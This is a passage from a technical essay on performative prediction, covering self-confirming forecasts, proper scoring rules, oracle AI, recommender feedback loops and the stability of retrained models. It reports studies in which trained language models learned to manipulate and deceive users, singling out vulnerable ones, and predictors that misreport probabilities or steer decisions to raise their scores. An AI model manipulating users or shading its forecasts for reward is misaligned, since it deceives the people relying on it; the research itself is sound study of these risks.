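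The researchers tested each mechanism separately. When they replaced population-based training with an outer loop that maximised total reward over an interval, the agents cooperated only if the interval was longer than one step. To test the correlation alone, they used Q-learning without an outer loop. Q-learning keeps a running estimate of the reward for each action. The agent mostly repeats its last move, so it usually observes cooperation after cooperation (reward 0) and defection after defection (reward −1/2), which can make cooperation look as good as defection.

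In 10 of 30 runs, the Q-learning agent cooperated most of the time, and longer runs of 50,000 steps showed the same pattern. But the agent had been given one artificial memory of defecting after a defection, and it began as if it had just cooperated. Without this setup, it always learned to defect. The result shows that a learner can fail without any outer loop, but not that this happens often.

### Moving learners between environments

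Krueger and colleagues propose a remedy called context swapping, which rotates the learners through the copies of the environment so that the benefit of one learner's sacrifice goes to the next learner. In Demski's terms, the rotation creates parasites. Context swapping cut the unwanted behaviour to nearly the level of ordinary training in both tests, and all the Q-learning runs passed. The main exception was a population of ten with an outer loop acting at every step, where the agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

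The remedy did not carry over to a more realistic setting. The researchers simulated a news site with ten types of user and ten types of article. A small neural network predicts which article a user will click, and the site puts that article at the top. Seeing an article at the top makes that type of user more interested in its topic, and users who like what they see become more likely to return. The predictions can therefore become more accurate because the network has improved or because the site's users have become more predictable.

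The users in this simulation change under any training method, because the researchers built it that way. The researchers tested whether an outer loop would make the change faster or larger, using 20 trials with 20 learners each. Every 10 steps, the outer loop replaced the least accurate learners with copies of the most accurate. It made no random adjustments in this experiment, so any effect it had came from the copying.

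With the outer loop, the learners became accurate sooner, the mix of users and their interests changed faster, and the users' interests changed more overall. The user base typically shrank to a single type within a few hundred steps. Because a better recommender would change its users more anyway, comparing learners of equal accuracy is more informative. Below 60% accuracy, there was less change with the outer loop than with ordinary training. Above 60%, there was more, which the researchers take to mean that only fairly strong predictors can pick up the incentive.

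Context swapping had no significant effect on how much the users changed, and it slowed learning when there was no outer loop. Krueger and colleagues think it doesn't suit this setting because the copies of the site drift apart, so the habits a learner picks up in one copy are wrong for the next. The findings held only when the mix of users started roughly even and changed faster than individual interests did. They call the environment an "extremely crude representation of reality", so the size of the effect is weak evidence about real news sites.

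The mechanism could still matter for recommender systems. A company that tests several recommenders on separate groups of users, and keeps whichever has the best figures after a few months, is running a slow outer loop. Each recommender keeps the same users throughout the test, so the ways it changes them can affect its own figures. Reassigning users at random every day would work like context swapping, though it would also hide long-term effects the company may want to measure.

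### Since 2020

These experiments appear to have no direct successor. Nobody seems to have published a test in 2025 or 2026 of whether a large model trained on real outcomes learns to shift those outcomes. The closest work is on related problems.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) used reinforcement learning to train language models on simulated user feedback, such as a thumbs up. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving properly with everyone else. But this training openly rewarded influence over users, so the result shows how selectively a model can pursue such an incentive once training reveals it.

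*MONA* (2025) proposes a safety method that makes an agent short-sighted by training it to maximise only the reward for its next action. This is meant to keep the agent from learning to exploit its reward over many steps. The reward includes an overseer's approval, based on the long-term consequences the overseer expects, so that the agent stays useful. The 2020 tests suggest a risk for any method of this kind. If developers train many short-sighted agents and then keep the ones with the best long-run results, the selection could bring back the long-term optimisation that the training left out.

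Developers now train language models to forecast real events. *LLMs Can Teach Themselves to Better Predict the Future* (2025) describes a model that learns from resolved questions on the betting site Polymarket, using only information available at an earlier date. *Future-as-Label* (2026) likewise hides later information from the forecaster, and a separate frozen model determines what happened. Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events* reports training on about 10,000 yes-or-no questions, with a higher reward for putting more probability on the real outcome. *AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to search for evidence and forecast the same event on several dates before it resolves, and scores each forecast with a proper scoring rule.

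The last two use reinforcement learning, which *Predictors as Agents* calls perverse for a predictor. It does no harm here as long as the forecasts in training can't affect the events, and they can't when the questions already have answers. The protection comes from the data, not the learning algorithm. If a company used the same method on live forecasts that its customers acted on, each reward would include the effect of the forecast, and the predictor that began by announcing A 70% of the time would learn to announce B.

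## A bank-run forecast and the rules for scoring it

Most people who argued about oracles in 2019 assumed that a predictor rewarded for accuracy would make a self-confirming prediction, and worried about which one. Armstrong's simulation had already given some reason to doubt this, since the oracles that searched for the lowest loss settled on numbers that didn't come true. In December 2022, Treutlein and Hudson's *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points* examined whether an oracle would have an incentive to announce a fixed point at all, a question on which they knew of no earlier work. The main result of their longer 2023 paper with Caspar Oesterheld and Emery Cooper is that a predictor that maximises its expected score, and takes its own influence into account, will generally announce a probability it doesn't believe.

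### The newspaper's best forecast

Oesterheld and colleagues imagine a newspaper whose AI forecasts whether a certain bank will suffer a run. Readers use the forecast when they decide whether to withdraw their money. If the newspaper announces a probability p, the actual probability of a run is

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

The subtracted term is zero at 10%, 60% and 90%, so these are the fixed points. The paper gives the curve and its fixed points but not the scores below, which come from applying the quadratic rule to the curve.

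| Announced chance of a run | True chance after the announcement | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8.1% | 0.838 |
| 3.1% | 8.2% | 0.844 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.820 |
| 50% | 47.6% | 0.500 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.520 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.820 |
| 95% | 92.8% | 0.865 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.892 |

If the forecaster announces 100%, the curve gives a run probability of 1 − 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.946. The forecast scores 1 if the run happens and −1 if it doesn't, so its expected score is 0.946 − 0.054 = 0.892. The expected score rises as the announcement goes from about 52% to 100%, and the best low forecast, about 3%, scores only 0.844.

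So the AI tells its readers that a run is certain, and a run follows about 95% of the time. A forecast of 10% would have been accurate and much better for the depositors, but it scores lower. Under the logarithmic rule, a certain forecast that turns out wrong gets an infinite penalty, so the highest-scoring forecast is about 97%, and the true chance of a run is then about 94%.

### Why it overshoots

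For a yes-or-no event, the quadratic score of someone who announces p when the true probability is q can be rewritten as

q² + (1 − q)² − 2(p − q)².

The first two terms add up to the score an honest forecaster would get, which rises as the event becomes more predictable. The last term is the penalty for misreporting. If the newspaper forecasts 90%, it scores 0.82 with no penalty. If it forecasts 100%, the first two terms add up to 0.898 and the penalty is 0.006.

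A forecaster can similarly raise its score at almost every fixed point by misreporting slightly, because the penalty grows with the square of the misreport while the gain in predictability grows in proportion to it. Raising the forecast from 90% to 91% adds about 0.010 to the predictability terms and brings a penalty of about 0.00003.

The 2022 post explains the incentive with a betting market. Suppose a ticket pays $1 if there is a run, and a trader has bought one at each price from 51 to 90 cents. With the bank's curve, buying ten more at 91 to 100 cents pushes the chance of a run from 90% to 94.6%. The ten new tickets cost 95.5 cents on average and are worth 94.6 each, so the trader loses 9 cents on them. But the first forty are now worth 4.6 cents more each, a gain of $1.84. One commenter thought this might be why people are systematically overconfident, if confidence makes success more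 likely.

The same commenter suggested removing the pull towards extreme forecasts by finding a scoring rule under which every honest forecast has the same expected score. A 2007 theorem by Gneiting and Raftery rules this out. Under any strictly proper rule, the expected score of an honest report is a strictly convex function of the probability (its graph curves upwards everywhere), so some honest reports have a higher expected score than others. If the function were flat, every report would get the same expected score, honest or not.

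Oesterheld and colleagues prove two results from this. First, for any strictly proper rule and any point strictly between 0 and 1, there is a feedback function that has a slope below 1 and that point as its only fixed point, yet some other report scores higher. Second, if the feedback function is drawn at random from a suitably smooth family, the probability that the best report is a fixed point strictly between 0 and 1 is zero. For a yes-or-no forecast, such a fixed point can be the best report only if the forecast has no influence at that exact point, or if the point is at the bottom of the convex curve, which is 50% for the quadratic rule.

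The second result does not cover forecasts of 0% and 100%. If forecasting a 100% chance of a run made the run certain, the forecast would be self-confirming and earn the highest possible score. The steeper election curve had fixed points of this kind at both 0% and 100%. The theorems therefore give little reassurance about the most extreme self-confirming predictions, which are the ones Armstrong feared.

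### How large the error gets

A straight-line feedback function shows how the error depends on influence. The calculation is not in the paper, though it agrees with the paper's bounds. Let p* be the fixed point and a the slope, with a below ½. Under the quadratic rule, the best report is (1 − a)/(1 − 2a) times as far from 50% as p* is, unless that takes it past 0% or 100%. For a fixed point of 60%:

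| Slope a | Best report | True probability | Error in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 60% | 0 |
| 0.1 | 61.3% | 60.1% | 1.1 |
| 0.25 | 65% | 61.3% | 3.8 |
| 0.4 | 80% | 68% | 12 |
| 0.5 | 100% | 80% | 20 |
| 0.75 | 100% | 90% | 10 |
| 0.9 | 100% | 96% | 4 |

When its forecasts have little influence, the forecaster exaggerates slightly. At a slope of 0.5, as in the first election curve, it forecasts 100% for an event that is only 80% likely. At steeper slopes the error shrinks because the event's probability follows the forecast more closely, but the forecast stays 40 points from the fixed point.

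The paper's general bound has the same structure. The error of the best report is at most the slope of the feedback function times a ratio that depends on the scoring rule. The numerator is how fast the honest score rises as the forecast changes, and the denominator is how sharply the honest score curves, which determines how much a misreport lowers the score. For a yes-or-no forecast under the quadratic rule, the error is at most the slope times the report's distance from 50%, and therefore at most half the slope. Under the logarithmic rule, the largest error is about a fifth of the slope. With a slope of 0.25, the error can reach 12.5 percentage points under the quadratic rule and roughly 5 under the logarithmic rule.

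The distance from the fixed point is at most the error bound divided by 1 − a, the same factor that made the perverse donor so expensive. As the slope a approaches 1, this limit becomes too large to be useful. One of the paper's curves rises from 2.4% to 80% with a slope of 0.97 and then stays flat, so 80% is the only fixed point. Under the quadratic rule the best report there is 0%, which makes the true probability 2.4%. That report is off by only 2.4 points, but it is 80 points from the only forecast that would be exactly right.

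Oesterheld and colleagues also simulated forecasts over five outcomes, scored with the quadratic rule. They drew 1,000 random feedback functions in which each outcome's true probability was a weighted sum of the announced probabilities. They abandoned 52 runs that took longer than two minutes. For each of the remaining 948, they found the best report and compared it with the truth and the fixed point.

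The average error was 0.100 and the average distance to the fixed point was 0.152. Both are straight-line distances between lists of five probabilities. Overstating one outcome by 7 percentage points and understating another by 7 gives an error of about 0.1. The middle half of the runs had errors between 0.042 and 0.138.

The error correlated less with influence (0.31) than with the fixed point's distance from an even split (0.41). Exaggerating an accurate forecast improves the score more when the forecast is already lopsided. The bounds based on influence alone were loose, on average 0.4 above the actual error.

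These numbers are a limited guide to real forecasts because the simulated forecasts strongly influenced events. The paper's fitted line implies an average slope of about 0.56, and few real forecasts move events that much. The simulation's functions were also linear, unlike the bank's. Still, it makes it hard to dismiss the problem as a peculiarity of one unusual curve.

### Changing the stakes

When there are two possible outcomes, a designer can make the error negligible by choosing a suitable scoring rule. Oesterheld and colleagues use a family of exponential rules in which the honest score grows like e^(Kp), where K is a constant that the designer picks. Unless the best report is 0% or 100%, its error is the slope of the feedback function divided by K, so a large enough K makes the error as small as the designer likes.

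On the bank's curve with K = 100, the highest-scoring report is a 91.5% chance of a run, and the true chance is 90.9%. This forecast is nearly accurate, but it is close to the worst of the three fixed points. The rule gives higher scores to high probabilities of whichever event the designer puts in the formula. If the designer puts in "no run" instead, the highest-scoring report becomes a 9.4% chance of a run, and the true chance is 9.8%.

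Choosing a score that favours one outcome is convenient when everybody agrees which outcome is better, as they mostly do about bank runs but don't about elections. A designer who has to decide for each question which outcome the score should favour is writing down values again, which oracles were supposed to make unnecessary.

The exponential rule makes the stakes very uneven. With K = 100, the same misreport is penalized about 17 million times as heavily when the true probability is two-thirds as when it is one-half. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that nobody could sensibly pay a human forecaster millions of dollars for accuracy near two-thirds and a few cents near one-half. An AI trained on such a score might become much worse at forecasting probabilities near one-half. They also prove that any rule that guarantees a small error must have stakes whose unevenness grows exponentially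 as the permitted error shrinks, even for probabilities between a quarter and three-quarters.

With three or more outcomes, uneven stakes are not enough to keep a forecast honest. Suppose the bank can fail in a run, survive, or be bought by a rival. A forecast is then a point in a triangle, and contour lines on the triangle connect the honest reports that earn the same score. Every strictly proper rule has a stretch of contour that is nearly straight, where a small misreport along the line barely lowers the score. The proof constructs a world in which such a misreport shifts the true probabilities across the contours, towards higher scores. In the bank's case, the newspaper might overstate the chance of a takeover because talk of one makes depositors behave more predictably. Steeper stakes don't help, because they raise the reward for misreporting along with the penalty. The problem doesn't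 arise with two outcomes, because a forecast is then a single number and can't move along a contour.

When influence is weak, though, the proof guarantees only that every rule leaves an error of at least about 0.013 times the slope. Oesterheld and colleagues don't try to find the largest such number, so the true minimum may be much higher. They show only that the minimum is proportional to the influence, so it is zero when there is no influence.

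### Leaving the influence out

All of this concerns a predictor that chooses its forecast and the world's reaction together, which the machine-learning literature calls performatively optimal. A predictor that ignores its influence behaves differently. Under the quadratic rule, when the announced probability p rises slightly, the expected score changes at the rate

4(f(p) − p) + (4p − 2)f′(p),

where f′(p) is the slope of the feedback function. The first term pulls the forecast towards the truth. The second rewards influence. A stop-gradient set-up drops the second term and keeps only the first, which is zero exactly where f(p) = p. At the bank's 90% fixed point, the whole expression is about 1.02, so a full optimiser pushes the forecast up. With the stop-gradient it is 0 and the forecast stays put.

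Treutlein and Hudson describe several procedures that have this property. The simplest is repeated retraining, in which the pollster publishes the last result as the next forecast. Another moves the forecast a small step in the direction of the first term. For yes-or-no forecasts, small enough steps converge to a nearby fixed point if the slope there is below 1, even if it is very negative. With small corrections, a pollster facing contrary voters would therefore settle on 60 instead of swinging between 0 and 100. Ordinary gradient descent on the observed outcomes also follows the first term on average, but reinforcement learning and outer loops like the one Krueger and colleagues tested reintroduce the second term.

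No-regret learning is a third route. An algorithm's regret is the gap between its total score and the score that the best alternative forecasts would have earned, and a no-regret algorithm makes the average gap shrink to zero. Treutlein and Hudson score the alternatives against the outcomes that actually occurred, after people heard the algorithm's own forecasts. They prove that, under mild conditions, an algorithm has no regret in this sense exactly when its average forecasting error goes to zero. It needn't settle on one fixed point and may move from one to another. If the alternatives were instead scored against the outcomes that would have occurred had people heard them, the algorithm would have to seek the best score, and it would overshoot like the newspaper.

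Oesterheld and colleagues also model a prediction market whose price is the average of the traders' forecasts, weighted by their capital. Each trader maximises their own expected score and knows the feedback function. A trader's error can't exceed the usual bound multiplied by that trader's share of the capital. With a slope of 1 and the quadratic rule, someone who holds 1% of the capital misreports by at most half a percentage point. If every trader is small, the equilibrium price is therefore close to a fixed point. This result fails if one trader is very large, and the small traders' forecasts are then more accurate than the price. The model covers a single round and assumes that an equilibrium exists.

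These procedures give honest forecasts that readers can rely on, but they don't determine which honest forecast readers get. With retraining on the bank's curve, that depends arbitrarily on the starting forecast. The curve's slope is 0.40 at 10% and 0.64 at 90%, so both of these fixed points attract forecasts, while the slope at 60% is 1.225, so that one repels them. Every start below 60% leads to 10%, and every start above 60% leads to 90%. A newspaper that starts at 50%, for example, is down to about 12% after ten rounds. The bank will probably survive if the first forecast is 59% and probably fail if it is 61%.

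Treutlein and Hudson still prefer this to a predictor that selects the fixed point based on its score, because nothing is then searching for the most predictable world. Designers could also try to use the system only where there is a single, safe fixed point. This seems right, but it would be difficult, because they would have to know the feedback function well enough to count its fixed points.

### What historical data leave open

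A real system might not learn the stop-gradient version. Hudson and Treutlein's *Underspecification of Oracle AI* considers a predictor trained on past events that it could not have influenced. On such data, a "consequence-blind" system, which ignores the consequences of its forecasts, and a "consequence-aware" system, which exploits them, make identical predictions and get identical losses. They differ only when people start acting on the answers. Hudson and Treutlein would prefer a consequence-blind system but don't know how to make training more likely to produce one.

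Their example has two fixed points: if the oracle announces an 80% chance of A, the chance is 80%, and if it announces 30%, the chance is 30%. Under the quadratic rule, the expected scores are 0.68 and 0.58, so an oracle that maximises its expected score announces 80%. If an oracle only reports its own estimate, something other than the score determines which fixed point it announces.

Hudson and Treutlein see some reason to expect training to produce the simple reporter. Both kinds of system must estimate the probabilities, but a score maximiser must also work out what to announce given those estimates, and this extra step never improves its score on historical data. If training favours simpler solutions, it should tend to leave the step out. The argument is plausible, but it concerns only tendencies, and they present it that way. They also describe a worse possibility, in which the system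 learns to make its forecasts accurate in hindsight. After announcing a run, such a system would have a reason to help cause it if it could.

Hudson and Treutlein suggest that self-confirming forecasts will usually look good to the people who hear them, because people don't go along with a forecast that ends badly for them. They note an exception where acting on a bad forecast is in each person's own interest, and give the example of selling shares when the market is about to fall. A bank run fits this exception, because each depositor who believes the 90% forecast is right to withdraw.

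### Scoring two predictors against each other

Hudson then looked for a rule that rewards honest forecasts even when the predictor fully understands its influence. In his example, a hospital gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. One type of patient has a 90% risk without extra care and a 20% risk with it. No forecast can be accurate for these patients, because any forecast up to 70% leaves the risk at 90% and any higher one lowers it to 20%. Under the quadratic rule, a forecast of exactly 70% has the highest expected score, 0.74, and the patient gets no extra care.

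One repair is to ask for two forecasts, one for each course of action, and let the hospital choose. This removes the feedback, because each forecast already assumes what the hospital will do. But the predictor can still influence the hospital's choice. If it honestly forecasts a 90% risk without extra care and 20% with it, the hospital provides the care and the predictor scores 0.68. If it claims that extra care would raise the risk above 90%, the hospital does nothing and the predictor scores 0.82.

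Othman and Sandholm proved in 2010 that no scoring rule for a single predictor avoids this if the rule treats all outcomes alike and the decision-maker always takes the action that looks best. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) shows that conditioning a forecast on the right variables gives it a correct answer that doesn't depend on the announcement, but that classical proper scoring rules still fail to elicit that answer.

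Hudson's solution is to ask at least two predictors and give each its own score minus the average score of the others. The predictability terms in the quadratic score are the same for both predictors, since both face the same outcome, so they cancel. With two predictors, each is left with

2 × (the rival's error)² − 2 × (its own error)².

A forecaster therefore gains nothing by steering the hospital towards a predictable death. The hospital also needs a suitable decision rule. In the main version, it takes the forecast it likes best for each action, then chooses the action whose selected forecast it likes most.

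By the theorem, it is then an equilibrium for everyone to report honestly, and in every equilibrium the decision-maker takes the action it would have chosen had it known the truth. Suppose both predictors claimed that extra care raises the risk to 95%. Each would score 0. Either could switch to the honest 20%, which would make the hospital choose extra care, and would score 1.125 while lowering the rival's score, so the shared lie is not an equilibrium. Hudson also proves that no other kind of symmetric rule does this, so he doesn't expect such incentives to arise by accident.

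The theorem assumes that all the predictors know the true probabilities. Without this assumption, a predictor can gain by lying, as in the following example, which is not Hudson's. Both predictors know that treatment X carries a 40% risk. Treatment Y carries a 50% risk, which A knows, but B believes it is 90%. If both are honest, the hospital picks X and both score 0. If A claims that Y carries a 39% risk, the hospital picks Y, the worse treatment, and A scores about 0.30 because B's forecast for Y was so far off. Hudson lists weakening the assumption as future work, and thinks the assumption matters less when both predictors are copies of one model. But copies may also share their mistakes, and then neither has an incentive to correct them.

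The theorem also gives predictors a strict incentive to be honest only about the action the decision-maker takes. A different decision rule makes honesty strictly optimal for every action by always picking one on which the predictors disagree. But under that rule, the slightest noise in a forecast would make the hospital choose more or less at random. A milder variant lets the decision-maker randomise among actions it would find acceptable anyway.

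Hudson tested the idea in a small simulation with eight actions, eight possible outcomes and a randomly generated truth. He deliberately let the model learn from its effect on the user's choice during training. Without any remedy, the model became more accurate about whichever action the user took but less accurate about the actions overall, because it had learned to push the user towards easy cases. The user's gains levelled off early. When the model trained against a copy of itself on the zero-sum score, its accuracy and the user's gains kept rising. In a second experiment, on models that had already learned to manipulate, scoring two slightly different predictions from the same model against each other reduced the manipulation faster and further than only removing the incentive for it.

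The evidence comes from a toy environment, and the method needs a list of actions specified in enough detail that the predictor can't influence how they are carried out. In Hudson's example, a diner asks only which restaurant to choose, so the predictor can still influence what the diner orders. The list can be long, because the number of comparisons needed grows only with the logarithm of its length. The method is harder to apply to the newspaper, because its forecast goes to thousands of depositors who each decide separately, and no one person can choose the action on which the forecast would be conditional.

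## A credit model retrained on its own effects

A lender's credit model makes a forecast for every applicant, and the lender refits the model to new data from time to time. If the forecasts change how borrowers behave, each version learns from data that the previous version helped to produce. In *Performative Prediction* (2021), first released in February 2020, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues gave this loop its name in machine learning and worked out the conditions under which it settles.

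"Performative Prediction" opens with the example of a bank that expects an applicant to default and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. With invented numbers, suppose 4% of a group of borrowers would default at the lowest rate, and each percentage point in the forecast raises the interest rate enough to add 0.6 points to defaults. A model fitted to old low-rate loans forecasts 4%, and 6.4% default. The model retrained on those loans forecasts 6.4%, and 7.8% default. With further retraining the forecasts approach 10%, the level at which the forecast matches the default rate it produces. The model is then accurate, although six of every ten defaults would not have happened at the lowest rate.

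### Stable models and optimal models

Perdomo and colleagues represent a model by its parameters θ, such as the weights a credit score gives to income and debt. Deploying the model produces a distribution of data, D(θ). The function D, called the distribution map, plays the same role as the feedback function f did for a single forecast. A loss function measures how badly the model does on each data point, and the model's performative risk is its average loss on the data its own deployment produces.

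A model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk, which is a model's average loss on the data its own deployment would produce. A deployed model is performatively stable if no other model has a lower average loss on the data the deployed model produces. A developer who retrains a stable model on that data gets the same model back.

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin. Before each toss the forecaster sees a feature X, which is +1 or −1. The model forecasts heads with probability 0.5 + θX, and the true chance of heads is 0.5 + μX + εθX, where ε is the strength of the forecast's influence. The loss is the squared error. A model fitted to tosses that nobody had forecast has θ = μ, the stable model has θ = μ/(1 − ε), and the optimal one has θ = μ/(1 − 2ε). With μ = 0.2 and ε = 0.25, the formulas give these values for X = +1:

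| Model | θ | Forecast | True chance | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted to unforecast tosses | 0.2 | 70% | 75% | 0.190 |
| Stable | 0.267 | 76.7% | 76.7% | 0.179 |
| Optimal | 0.4 | 90% | 80% | 0.170 |

The optimal model exaggerates for the same reason as the newspaper that announced that a bank run was certain, since a more extreme forecast makes the coin more predictable. The optimal θ is (1 − ε)/(1 − 2ε) times the stable θ, the same ratio that the quadratic scoring rule gave for a straight-line feedback function.

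### When retraining settles

The main theorem uses three constants and concerns repeated risk minimisation, which means fitting a model to data gathered while the previous version was in use, deploying it and fitting again.

- The sensitivity, ε, limits how far the data move when the parameters move by one unit. Perdomo and colleagues measure the movement by the earth mover's distance, which is the smallest average distance that data points must travel to turn one distribution into the other.
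- The smoothness, β, limits how much the gradient of the loss changes when a data point moves by one unit. With a large β, a small shift in the data can pull the fit strongly in a new direction.
- The strong convexity, γ, is the least curvature of the loss as the parameters change. With a large γ, the loss has a steep-sided minimum that is hard to move.

By the theorem, when any two models are each retrained on their own data, the distance between the new models is at most εβ/γ times the distance between the old ones. If ε is below γ/β, this ratio is below 1, so there is exactly one stable model and retraining converges to it from any start. For a single forecast θ with the loss ½(z − θ)², where z is the outcome, β and γ are both 1. The retrained forecast is then the average of the latest outcomes, and the threshold is the familiar condition that the slope of f must stay below 1.

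This can take longer the closer the ratio is to 1. The theorem guarantees that the distance to the stable point falls to a hundredth of its starting value within about 9 rounds at a ratio of 0.5, 46 at 0.9 and 460 at 0.99. According to the survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), developers stop retraining once an update changes the weights by less than a set amount. This rule can mislead them when influence is strong, because at a ratio of 0.99, a model that moved by one unit in the last round can still be 99 units from the stable point. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (2024) proves that the theorem's rate can't be improved for this kind of retraining without stronger assumptions, and describes a faster method that also uses data from earlier versions of the model.

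Perdomo and colleagues show that retraining can fail if any one of the assumptions is dropped. Suppose θ lies between −1 and 1, the outcome is y = εθ, and the loss is βyθ, which has no curvature in θ. The best fit to any positive y is −1, and the best fit to any negative y is 1, so retraining jumps between −1 and 1 forever, even if ε is a millionth. In another example, the outcome is 1 when the forecast is below one half and 0 otherwise, so, as with the map of the contrary builders' road, no stable model exists.

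A developer can add the missing curvature by penalising large parameters, a standard technique called regularisation. The resulting model fits the data less closely.

### The credit simulation

Perdomo and colleagues tested the theorem by simulating a bank that scores loan applicants. They used 18,357 real records from a public credit-scoring competition, 45% of them from people who had defaulted. Each record had ten features, and the simulated applicants could change three of them: how much of their available credit they used, how many credit lines they had open, and how many real-estate loans they had.

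The bank fits a logistic regression, a standard model for yes-or-no outcomes, with a penalty on large weights. Each applicant wants a low predicted risk but loses utility for changing a feature, and the loss grows with the square of the change. The applicant's best response is to shift each changeable feature by ε times its weight in the model. Every feature is scaled to a standard deviation of 1, so applicants move a feature with a weight of 0.1 by 0.001 standard deviations when ε is 0.01, and by 8 when ε is 80.

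Retraining converged within a few rounds for small ε and diverged for large ε. The theorem guarantees convergence only when ε is below γ/β. The penalty made γ about 0.054 and β was at least 2, so γ/β was at most 0.027, and only one of the tested values, ε = 0.01, was below it. A version that takes a single gradient step each round instead of refitting completely also converged for small ε, although none of the tested values met the theorem's condition for that version. The conditions therefore seem stricter than necessary, at least on these data. In a smaller run with two features, the stable model was close to the optimal one at a small ε, but the model oscillated at a large ε.

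The researchers used real records but chose how applicants would react, so the simulation can't measure how strongly real borrowers respond. It also leaves out the loop from the paper's opening example. Applicants change their features to look safer, but whether they default is fixed by the original records, so a forecast can't cause a default.

### Retraining to the worst model

Retraining is only useful if it converges to a good model. The 2020 paper proved that every stable model lies within 2Lε/γ of every optimal one, where L is how fast the loss can change as the data change. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) pointed out that L is often so large that this bound rules nothing out. It also proved that the only stable model can be the one with the highest performative risk, and that its loss can exceed the optimum by any amount.

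Their example works in one dimension. The model is a number θ between −10 and 10, deploying it produces the data point z = εθ, and the loss is −βθz + (γ/2)θ². Set β = γ = 1 and ε = 0.75. The best fit to a given z is θ = z, so each retraining multiplies θ by 0.75 and pulls it towards 0. But on its own data a model has a loss of −0.75θ² + 0.5θ² = −0.25θ², which is highest at exactly 0. Starting from θ = 8:

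| Round | θ | Loss on the previous round's data | Loss once deployed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | – | −16 |
| 2 | 6 | −18 | −9 |
| 3 | 4.5 | −10.1 | −5.1 |
| 4 | 3.4 | −5.7 | −2.8 |
| 5 | 2.5 | −3.2 | −1.6 |
| 11 | 0.45 | −0.10 | −0.05 |

Each refit looks like an improvement before the data shift. In round 2 the developer refits to lower the loss from −16 to an expected −18, but the data then shift and the actual loss is −9. The best models are at the limits, 10 and −10, with a loss of −25. If the limits were 1,000 and −1,000, the best loss would be −250,000, and retraining would still end at 0.

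This happens whenever ε lies between γ/(2β) and γ/β, here between 0.5 and 1. Below 0.5, the model at 0 is both stable and optimal. Above 1, retraining pushes θ away from 0 until it reaches a limit and stays there, and that limit is the best model. Within the range where the convergence theorem applies, stronger influence can therefore change the result of retraining from the best model to the worst.

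The example depends on an unusual loss. With β = γ = 1, Miller and colleagues' loss is half the squared error, ½(z − θ)² = ½z² − θz + ½θ², without the ½z² term. Leaving out that term doesn't affect retraining, because the old data are already fixed, but it matters once the model changes new data. With the term restored, the deployed loss is ½(1 − ε)²θ², so the model at 0 is best and its forecast is perfect. The unlimited gap therefore arises because this loss is lower for some data for reasons other than accuracy. Many businesses have losses like that, for example when they care about sales.

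When only accuracy counts, a self-confirming forecast of a yes-or-no event can do only limited damage. If the event happens with the forecast probability p, the average squared error is p(1 − p), which is at most 0.25.

### Accurate forecasts that explain nothing

That ceiling can be reached. Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon had proved that correct public forecasts exist, but they gave no practical way to find them. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) showed that a forecaster can always find accurate ones efficiently, however the forecasts affect outcomes.

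Accuracy here means calibration, so events forecast at 70% happen 70% of the time. Perdomo's stronger version, multicalibration, also requires this within many groups of people specified in advance. The method uses existing algorithms that stay calibrated even against an opponent who picks each outcome after seeing the forecast. One of them gives more weight to past errors made on similar cases with similar forecasts, then predicts the probability at which the weighted errors cancel out. After n rounds, the forecaster keeps all n versions and draws one at random for each new forecast. The remaining error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n.

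This answers much of Palacio-Vera's objection to the 1954 proofs, that the forecaster would have to know every equation of the model, because Perdomo's forecaster needs only the record of forecasts and outcomes. The reaction can also be arbitrarily abrupt. But the result assumes that forecasts may influence people's outcomes and not the features the model uses, so it doesn't cover applicants who adjust their credit lines.

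Perdomo then shows that the guarantee can allow very poor forecasts. Suppose that an event's true chance is one percentage point above the forecast when the forecast is 50% or less, and one point below it otherwise, so no single forecast is exactly right. A forecaster who alternates at random between 50% and slightly more is right on average, and the event happens about half the time. The average squared error is then 0.25, the worst possible in this setting, and the forecasts explain none of the variation in outcomes. A forecaster who always announced 0% would be off by one point and have an average squared error of 0.01.

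The donor reacted in the same way, adding £1 to any forecast below a million and taking £1 off any other. A forecaster who started at 90% and kept retraining would drop one point per round and reach 50% after 40 rounds. With the donor, the drift was fairly harmless because it ended near the original cheque, but here it makes an event that could have been almost certain as unpredictable as a coin toss. Perdomo adds that someone who saw only the resulting data might conclude that the predictor was excellent and had no influence on events.

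### When influence is strong

The 2020 theorem requires predictions to have a small, smooth influence on outcomes, and many real decisions don't meet that condition. For example, schools in Wisconsin give extra help to pupils whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a cutoff, and the actual graduation rate jumps at that point. Because of the jump, no finite sensitivity ε exists.

Better algorithms probably can't find stable models above the threshold in general. Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) proved in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* that once εβ/γ slightly exceeds 1, finding even an approximately stable model is PPAD-complete. PPAD is a class of problems that includes finding a Nash equilibrium. Their solutions are guaranteed to exist, often by a fixed-point theorem, but nobody has found a fast general method for finding them. The result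 holds even for a squared-error loss and a straight-line reaction. It applies to models with many parameters, since with one parameter a developer can close in on the crossing point by repeatedly halving the interval. Anagnostides and colleagues also warn against raising the penalty until the ratio falls below 1, because this can remove the meaningful stable points.

In *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, Farina and Perdomo (2026) avoid the difficulty by allowing a mixture of models. The institution picks one model at random from a set for each use. The mixture is stable if no single model would have a lower average loss on all the data that the mixture produces. They prove that the successive models any no-regret algorithm produces form such a mixture, however people react.

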